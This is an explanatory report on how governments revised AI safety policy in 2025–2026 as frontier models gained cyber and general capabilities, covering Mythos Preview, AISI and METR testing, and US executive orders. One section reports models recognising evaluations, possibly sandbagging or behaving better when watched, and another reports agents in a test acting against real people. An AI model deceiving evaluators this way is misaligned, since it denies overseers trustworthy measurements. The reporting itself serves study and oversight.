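# How governments revise AI safety policy when AI models rapidly become more capable

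## What counts as a change in AI safety policy?

AI safety policy consists of the laws, orders, agreements and testing programmes with which governments try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Governments have revised it often since 2025 because the models keep improving. The strongest push for change came in April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Bhutia's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, Anthropic thought the model was too powerful to release to the public. A few critical organisations got access first so that they could patch weaknesses in their own systems. Officials in several countries then reconsidered what they ask of AI companies, and responded with some laws and many other measures.

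### Frontier models and their dangers

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, from writing code to operating a computer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so today's frontier model will be an ordinary one in a year or two. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, deliberately defines frontier models loosely, by capability, with no fixed size or amount of computing. Lawmakers find a loose definition harder to use because companies have to know whether a law applies to them. Many have therefore used a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

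A capability gain is an increase in what models can do, as shown in tests or real use. Officials worry mostly about three kinds of danger from such gains.

The reaction to Mythos was about the danger of cyber attacks, since models can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A second danger is biological and chemical weapons, because models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. The third is loss of control, meaning AI systems that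 operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The evidence for this danger leans more on laboratory studies and theory, but governments do consider it. British ministers told Parliament in February 2025 that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Bias, privacy, copyright and jobs matter to governments too, but officials mostly handle them under other headings.

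Officials face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities rise quickly and evidence about their effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in a rule that does not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

### Who takes part

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the models and most of the information about them. They disagree about regulation. Bhutia writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once argued for strict government oversight and now opposes approval before launch, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a model's release blocked or reversed if the model fails safety tests.

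Two government bodies specialise in pre-release evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before users get it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the first publicly backed institute of its kind, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Neither body can fine a company or forbid a release.

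The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has statutory backing. It supervises the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including the extra safety duties for systemic-risk models, which the Act treats as capable enough to need them.

Security agencies have gained influence since Mythos. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems are covered frontier models, meaning models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the order gives this role to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST.

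Legislatures also change AI safety policy. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can bind a private company only where a statute already gives the president that power, so new duties with penalties generally require legislation. The most prominent American example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.

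### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

A policy instrument is a tool a government uses to change behaviour. The simplest way to rank AI safety policy instruments is by what the state can do to a developer that refuses to comply. The examples below draw partly on the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, and on the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that announced AISI's new name.

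| Instrument | What it asks of a developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Nothing | The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments recognised particular risks at the frontier of AI |
| Voluntary agreement | Whatever the developer has accepted | Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release (Congressional Research Service) |
| Transparency duty | To publish information | SB 53 obliges the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks (Goodwin) |
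| Reporting duty | To tell an authority | SB 53 also obliges them to report critical safety incidents to a state office |
| Compulsory evaluation | To test a model, or let others test it | The EU AI Act obliges developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by simulated attack |
| Licence | To wait for permission | China requires a security assessment and registration before many public chatbots launch, which works much like a licence |
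| Ban | To stop, or never start | Britain's plan of 2025 to outlaw owning AI tools optimised for making child sexual abuse images (UK government) |

In the reporting row, an incident reporting duty means a duty to tell a public authority about near misses as well as serious harm. Qiao and colleagues examined 24 countries, with a cut-off of 31 August 2026, and found stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of them.

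A developer may be legally free to decline a voluntary agreement but think it unwise to do so, if the government asking is also a customer or has other powers it could use. Ropes & Gray's full title describes the June 2026 framework as voluntary "with mandatory implications". The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider the order alongside the administration's demand that Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model, and examine how that demand affects industry compliance. The table ranks only what the law can compel, so it doesn't predict what companies will do.

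### Four things that can change

Political scientists have long argued over how to measure policy change. *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall 1993), a study of British economic policymaking, provides the best-known scheme. In a first-order change, officials adjust the setting of an existing instrument. In a second-order change, they also alter the instruments but keep the same goals. In a third-order change, they change the settings, the instruments and the ranking of goals. Hall calls third-order changes relatively rare in the passages that Hudson reproduces in *Orders of change*.

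AI safety policy needs a slightly different division, because so much of it is voluntary and so many bodies compete to run it. Four things can change separately:

- the declared stance, which is what a government says it wants;
- the instrument;
- the legal force of that instrument;
- the body in charge.

Executive Order 14409 created a new policy instrument but left legal force unchanged. Under its framework, a developer can let officials examine a covered frontier model as much as 30 days ahead of other trusted partners, and the NSA's director decides which models count. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, calls the framework voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Bhutia wrongly reported that Trump had made screening compulsory,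 an easy mistake if one looks only at the new instrument. SB 53 changed legal force instead, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary company commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce.

A government's stance can also change without changing companies' duties. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that SI means whatever US law already defined as AI, and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was given 60 days to draft a definition for Congress to consider. Technology executives signed a separate "SI accord" alongside the order, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs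 executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. A headline quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court would enforce it. Neither the order nor the accord gave developers new legal duties to the government. The new name has also spread slowly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December.

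Other renamings are harder to interpret. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI, he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised to free innovators from it. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. The two are mostly discussing different things. The stance did shift, as Carvao argues, but under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the institute stayed inside NIST and kept its main instrument, voluntary agreements under which it evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical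 dangers.

### Where governments stood at the start of 2025

Béland and Powell, writing about social policy, point out that any claim of policy change needs a starting date as well as categories. January 2025 is a convenient starting date because few binding rules for frontier developers were in force yet.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 declared that AI must be safe and secure and called for standardised evaluations. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Within days he signed another order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). NIST's access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and a few months earlier California's Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.

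The European Union had enacted the most law. Its AI Act had been in force since August 2024, but the duties for general-purpose models would not begin until August 2025. Britain tested models with the developers' consent. Its ministers had promised legislation for the most powerful models but had not published a bill. China already required security assessments and registration for public generative AI services, chiefly to control the content those services produce. South Korea's National Assembly had passed a broad AI law in December 2024 that would take effect in January 2026. Japan, India and Australia relied mainly on guidelines.

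### Did the capability gain cause the revision?

When a government tightens its rules two months after a striking new model appears, the reason may be the model, but it may also be new ministers brought in by an election, an accident that frightened the public, or a year of lobbying over the text. *Re-Visiting the New Orthodoxy of Policy Dynamics* (Howlett and Cashore, 2007) describes a standard view among scholars that policy stays steady until an outside disturbance changes it. In 2025 and 2026, several disturbances were usually under way at once, so a new model can't be assumed to be the one that changed policy.

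Some cases are easy to classify. The repeal of Executive Order 14110 followed a change of president. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the repeal as Trump ending his predecessor's "overreaching" policies when he returned to office, and does not give a new model as a reason.

Executive Order 14409 is a more mixed case. Its timing and content both strongly support crediting Mythos. The order came about two months after Anthropic's announcement, and its threshold concerns cyber abilities, which were what had alarmed people. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a one-page summary, cites models that can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working exploits with little human help.

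Yet a capability gain does not explain why the order is so modest. Trump called off a signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared the order would weaken America's lead in AI. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the May draft with the signed text. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, some industry officials pushed for 14, and the final figure was 30. Cutting the number of days is a first-order change in Hall's terms, and it is much more consistent with commercial pressure than with a gain in model capability.

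Sources disagree about how much the order weakened between May and June. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* describes the draft as a mandatory review. Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the two texts nearly identical, and BGR lists only two notable differences, the length of access and an added role for the Commerce Secretary. BGR would surely have listed a switch from mandatory to voluntary review, so the draft was probably voluntary too.

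California's lawmakers gave their reasons in the findings of California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which cite advances in model capabilities and an expert report that the governor had released. These findings are better evidence than timing alone, though legislators have an incentive to give a respectable motive. They also leave out the politics. The legislature had already passed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, so concern about frontier models was not new, and California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the official analysis of SB 53, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. Improving models may explain why California wanted a law, but they cannot explain why SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, since models had become more capable in between.

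Comparing countries helps a little in identifying what caused a revision. News of Mythos reached every government at about the same time, while elections, accidents and lobbying happened at different times in each country. The model is the likelier cause if several governments revised the same kind of rule in the months that followed, whereas a revision by only one probably had a domestic cause.

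## How do governments learn that AI models have become more capable?

The company that trains a frontier model is the first to know what the model can do. Officials find out later from their own tests, developers and outside researchers.

### Where officials get their evidence

Government testers are the most direct source. Britain's AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A UK government factsheet states that AISI tests models before and after release, and that it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and defence science agencies. Its findings can therefore reach national security officials before publication. CAISI does similar work in the United States under its voluntary agreements. Security agencies hold the most secret evidence, and outsiders cannot check how close a given model came to the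 NSA's classified threshold.

Developers publish their own test results, usually in a "system card" that accompanies a new model, and talk to officials in private. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, mentions ongoing discussions with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive cyber abilities.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit, is the best-known independent evaluator. It partners with AISI, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and belongs to a NIST consortium. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises. This access matters because tests of public models can miss models that the companies are already using in-house.

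The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues gathers published research for governments, but it is updated slowly. The 2026 edition came out in February, two months before Mythos Preview. The report also overlaps with the other sources. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip calls METR's best-known chart a key reference for the report. A minister who hears of fast progress from both METR and the report may be hearing about the same measurements twice.

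### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it claimed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company wrote that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said the model had found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human steering.

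Anthropic described three examples in detail. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn ordinary user access into complete control of the machine.

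These examples are strong evidence because the software's maintainers had already patched the flaws. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets anyone confirm later that the company had the details when it published the hash. Outsiders could therefore check only a small part of the claim on the day of the announcement.

Anthropic gave two reasons for limiting the model's release. It expected other developers, some less careful, to reach similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to fix important software first. It also lacked safeguards good enough to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones on a less risky model. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, got access at launch, and Anthropic extended it to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical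 software. The company committed up to $100 million in free use and planned to charge after that. Its account of the model's abilities therefore also served to advertise the model, which gave officials good reason to want an independent assessment.

### What AISI measured

AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

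In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI grades these tasks from non-expert to expert. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each of those tasks tests one skill in isolation, but a real attack combines many steps. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. A range called The Last Ones imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control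 systems. It got stuck on the ordinary IT part, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

These scores could understate or overstate the model's abilities. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker with the money for more tokens might get better results. But the ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

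That conclusion supports Anthropic's claim of a large gain. It does not establish the stronger claim about surpassing nearly all humans, because AISI's networks are vulnerable by design. The patched flaws in OpenBSD and Linux are better evidence for the stronger claim.

The results also went out of date within weeks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The earlier version had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and with so few attempts the increase could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before.

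### How soon other models caught up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been released by 8 May, a month after Anthropic's announcement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. In AISI's May tests, the newer version of Mythos outperformed GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's lead on many measures lasted only weeks.

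GPT-5.5's quick catch-up with Mythos Preview fits a real and general gain in capability at least as well as it fits the sceptics' view that Anthropic exaggerated. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Both models then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, though it remained unclear whether this was a new pace or a single jump. For governments, this means that one company's restraint gives defenders only a little extra time, and that a rule written around one developer's model would soon have missed the next one.

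### Time horizons

Cyber tests cover only one danger. For a more general measure, officials often look to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. In simple form, the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a human time *t* is

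*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do half of any two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

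METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that pace horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the earlier pace. If that pace held, a law that took two years to negotiate would apply to models with horizons about a hundred times longer than those of the models available when negotiations began.

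Officials can trust the trend in METR's time horizons more than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human timings were systematically too fast or too slow. The doubling time could still change if METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

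A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google have released on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to convert scores from another benchmark index into time horizons, but other evidence points the same way. METR's own staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

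The objection matters more for employment policy than for cybersecurity policy. A time horizon is a poor guide to how many jobs AI could take over, but it is a better guide to how well AI can hack, because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

### Tests that models outgrow

An evaluation can rank models only while it contains tasks that they fail. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because so few tasks were still too hard for the model. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos Preview was the model that most alarmed governments, yet the most widely cited measure of general capability could show little more than that its capability was very high.

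Evaluators can write harder tasks, as METR had done by November, but this makes old and new scores harder to compare. In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low. METR's November result of about a working week is above the January guess, but it comes partly from different tasks, so it is hard to say by how much the models exceeded the forecast. AISI expects the same problem with its cyber ranges and plans to build ones with active defences.

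Testing is also slow and sometimes stops. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident, and announced on 1 October that most evaluation activity could resume (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

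### Models that recognise a test

Many models now show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. METR's *Notes* for November describe a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a honeypot, a temptation planted to see whether the model misbehaves.

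O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes two ways a model could spoil a test result if it recognises that it is being tested. It might underperform on purpose in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging, or it might act more safely than it would in real use. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator, adds that more capable models will probably be better at hiding such behaviour, so the problem would grow as the tests become more important.

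When models can tell they are being tested, officials have less reason to be reassured if a model fails a dangerous task or behaves well throughout. But a model can't fake completing a 32-step network attack, so AISI's findings on Mythos Preview hold whether or not the model recognised the exercise.

### What developers leave out

Even an evaluator with unusual access may be unable to share what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to withhold confidential information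 "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. That is better than leaving evidence out without saying so, but readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR itself was unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

A developer's report can be even weaker evidence when no outsider has reviewed it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff about their use of models, and METR criticized its sample size and the framing of its questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so an official with only the published text could not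 have seen how weak some of the support was.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", the choice between needless rules now and possible harm later. Waiting is risky because a rival model matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks within about two months, before an ordinary legislature could have passed a law. Acting early is also risky, because a government that treated the time-horizon chart as a forecast for the whole economy, despite the doubts about it, could regulate for abilities that models don't yet have.

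Governments can decide in advance what they will do when particular evidence appears, so that officials debate the rule before an emergency. The 2025 International AI Safety Report mentioned such frameworks, but they depend on reliable measurement. If a duty had applied to any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have said whether it applied to Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours.

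Governments can also require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, another approach the 2025 edition mentions. This helps with the delay, because developers learn what their models can do before governments do. It helps less with test awareness, because reassuring results from a company's tests are open to the same doubt as those from a government's.

Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and wants to reduce the shortage of evidence by having AI companies compete in publishing internal data, as OpenAI has begun to do. Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals is serious, though, because publication could speed up the progress that concerns officials. A public body could instead read the evidence in confidence, but everyone else would then have to trust that body.

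AISI responded to its Mythos results by urging organisations to apply security updates regularly, control access and keep comprehensive logs. These precautions are worth taking whether or not Anthropic exaggerated, and they require no forecast. It is much harder to think of an equally simple precaution against a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

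## Why did the United States drop its AI testing rules and then bring government testing back?

Before Mythos, the US federal government had never required developers to let it test a model before release. Under President Biden, it did require them to report the results of their own safety tests, but President Trump ended that requirement on 20 January 2025. Voluntary government testing continued, and the administration expanded it after Mythos. The expansion came only after weeks of infighting, during which Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order at short notice.

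### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's main instrument was *Executive Order 14110*, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Secretary to require continuing reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception. Biden's officials had described the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities, which made Mythos alarming, more than two years before Anthropic announced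 the model.

Until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, the order applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired or built a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the government would learn who could train such a model as well as who was doing it.

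Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its parameters), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had done on biological weapons, software exploits, self-replication and the use of tools to influence events. A company that had done none would have had no results to report. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department no power to block a release.

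The reporting duty was still compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. Journalists have described it as both stricter and looser than it was. Axios corrected *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* because the first version said the government ran the tests itself, and *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described Biden's approach as voluntary.

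### What Trump kept

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) justifies the repeal of Executive Order 14110 by saying that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The complaint was less about the reports than about the regulation that might follow. Vice President JD Vance had argued more broadly, at an international summit in Paris in February 2025, that onerous rules would unfairly benefit established companies. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, he also said that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety".

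When Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, he changed its priorities but kept its testing. In the Department of Commerce statement, he told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks". His examples left out models that evade human control, a risk named in Biden's order. CAISI would also assess rival countries' models and resist burdensome foreign rules on American technology. Carvao (2025) found the statement somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised both to free innovators from national security standards and to make sure their systems met them.

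The Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, combined deregulation with support for testing. The White House wanted agencies to repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI, and to consider limiting AI funding for states whose laws got in the way. But it also wanted the government to be "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models", and the news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would evaluate these risks in partnership with developers. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the full text, which also includes a research programme on controlling AI systems and suggests that regulators might in time use evaluations when applying existing law. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that CAISI cannot issue regulations, but that its evaluations could eventually lead to some.

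David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the most influential opponent of the 2026 order, had endorsed government testing ten months earlier. He was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the time, and he signed the plan's introduction with Kratsios and Marco Rubio.

Testing continued in practice too. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes joint security work under the plan. By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI must have done most of that work before the Mythos announcement, which came only four weeks earlier.

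### From Mythos to a planned order

Financial officials reacted quickly to Mythos. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting at the Treasury to warn them about the model. Bessent said that some banks were better at cybersecurity than others and that he wanted them to discuss best practice (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). He later led much of the administration's response.

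About a month before the announcement, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The White House now wanted agencies to have Mythos and worked on guidance that would let them get around the ban.

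The government also reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to the model, on national security grounds. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, calls this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but the government examined the expansion of its access programme less closely.

On 4 May, the *New York Times* reported that the administration was considering an executive order on vetting new models before release. The options included a formal government review, and some officials preferred a system that gave the government first access but no power to block a release. Axios reported that the White House had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Separately, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, was discussing a framework under which the Pentagon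 would test models before federal, state and local governments used them. One of Axios's sources said this work had begun before Mythos came out, so the model's release can't be the only reason for the renewed interest in testing.

The next day, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, when Biden was president. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI had since renegotiated them to reflect Trump's priorities. Five leading developers had therefore agreed to voluntary testing four weeks before Trump signed anything. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models themselves can do. Experts from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements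 also allow testing in classified settings, which looks like an expansion, because Lutnick's 2025 statement had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations.

### Who argued for what

Economic and technology advisers worried that new rules would complicate releasing models, while national security officials worried about a major AI-enabled cyberattack. Bessent was reportedly among those who took the risk seriously and wanted an order. Semafor counts officials at the National Economic Council and members of Vance's staff among the "accelerationists", who want AI to advance with as little regulation as possible.

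The National Economic Council was also divided. Its director, Kevin Hassett, suggested in May that the government might license models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, wanted the order to rule out mandatory licensing, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

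Departments also fought over who would run the tests. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading them through CAISI, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have the classified information or advanced cyber skills that the security agencies have, which is a good argument for involving those agencies in cyber tests. The Treasury had a weaker case for its role. The draft order put it in charge of a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, work that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST usually lead. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) could not see what expertise the Treasury had.

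Trump's supporters outside government disagreed as well. Steve Bannon, a former adviser, and more than 60 other allies signed a letter urging Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. Technology companies were also divided, with OpenAI and Anthropic favouring the voluntary system.

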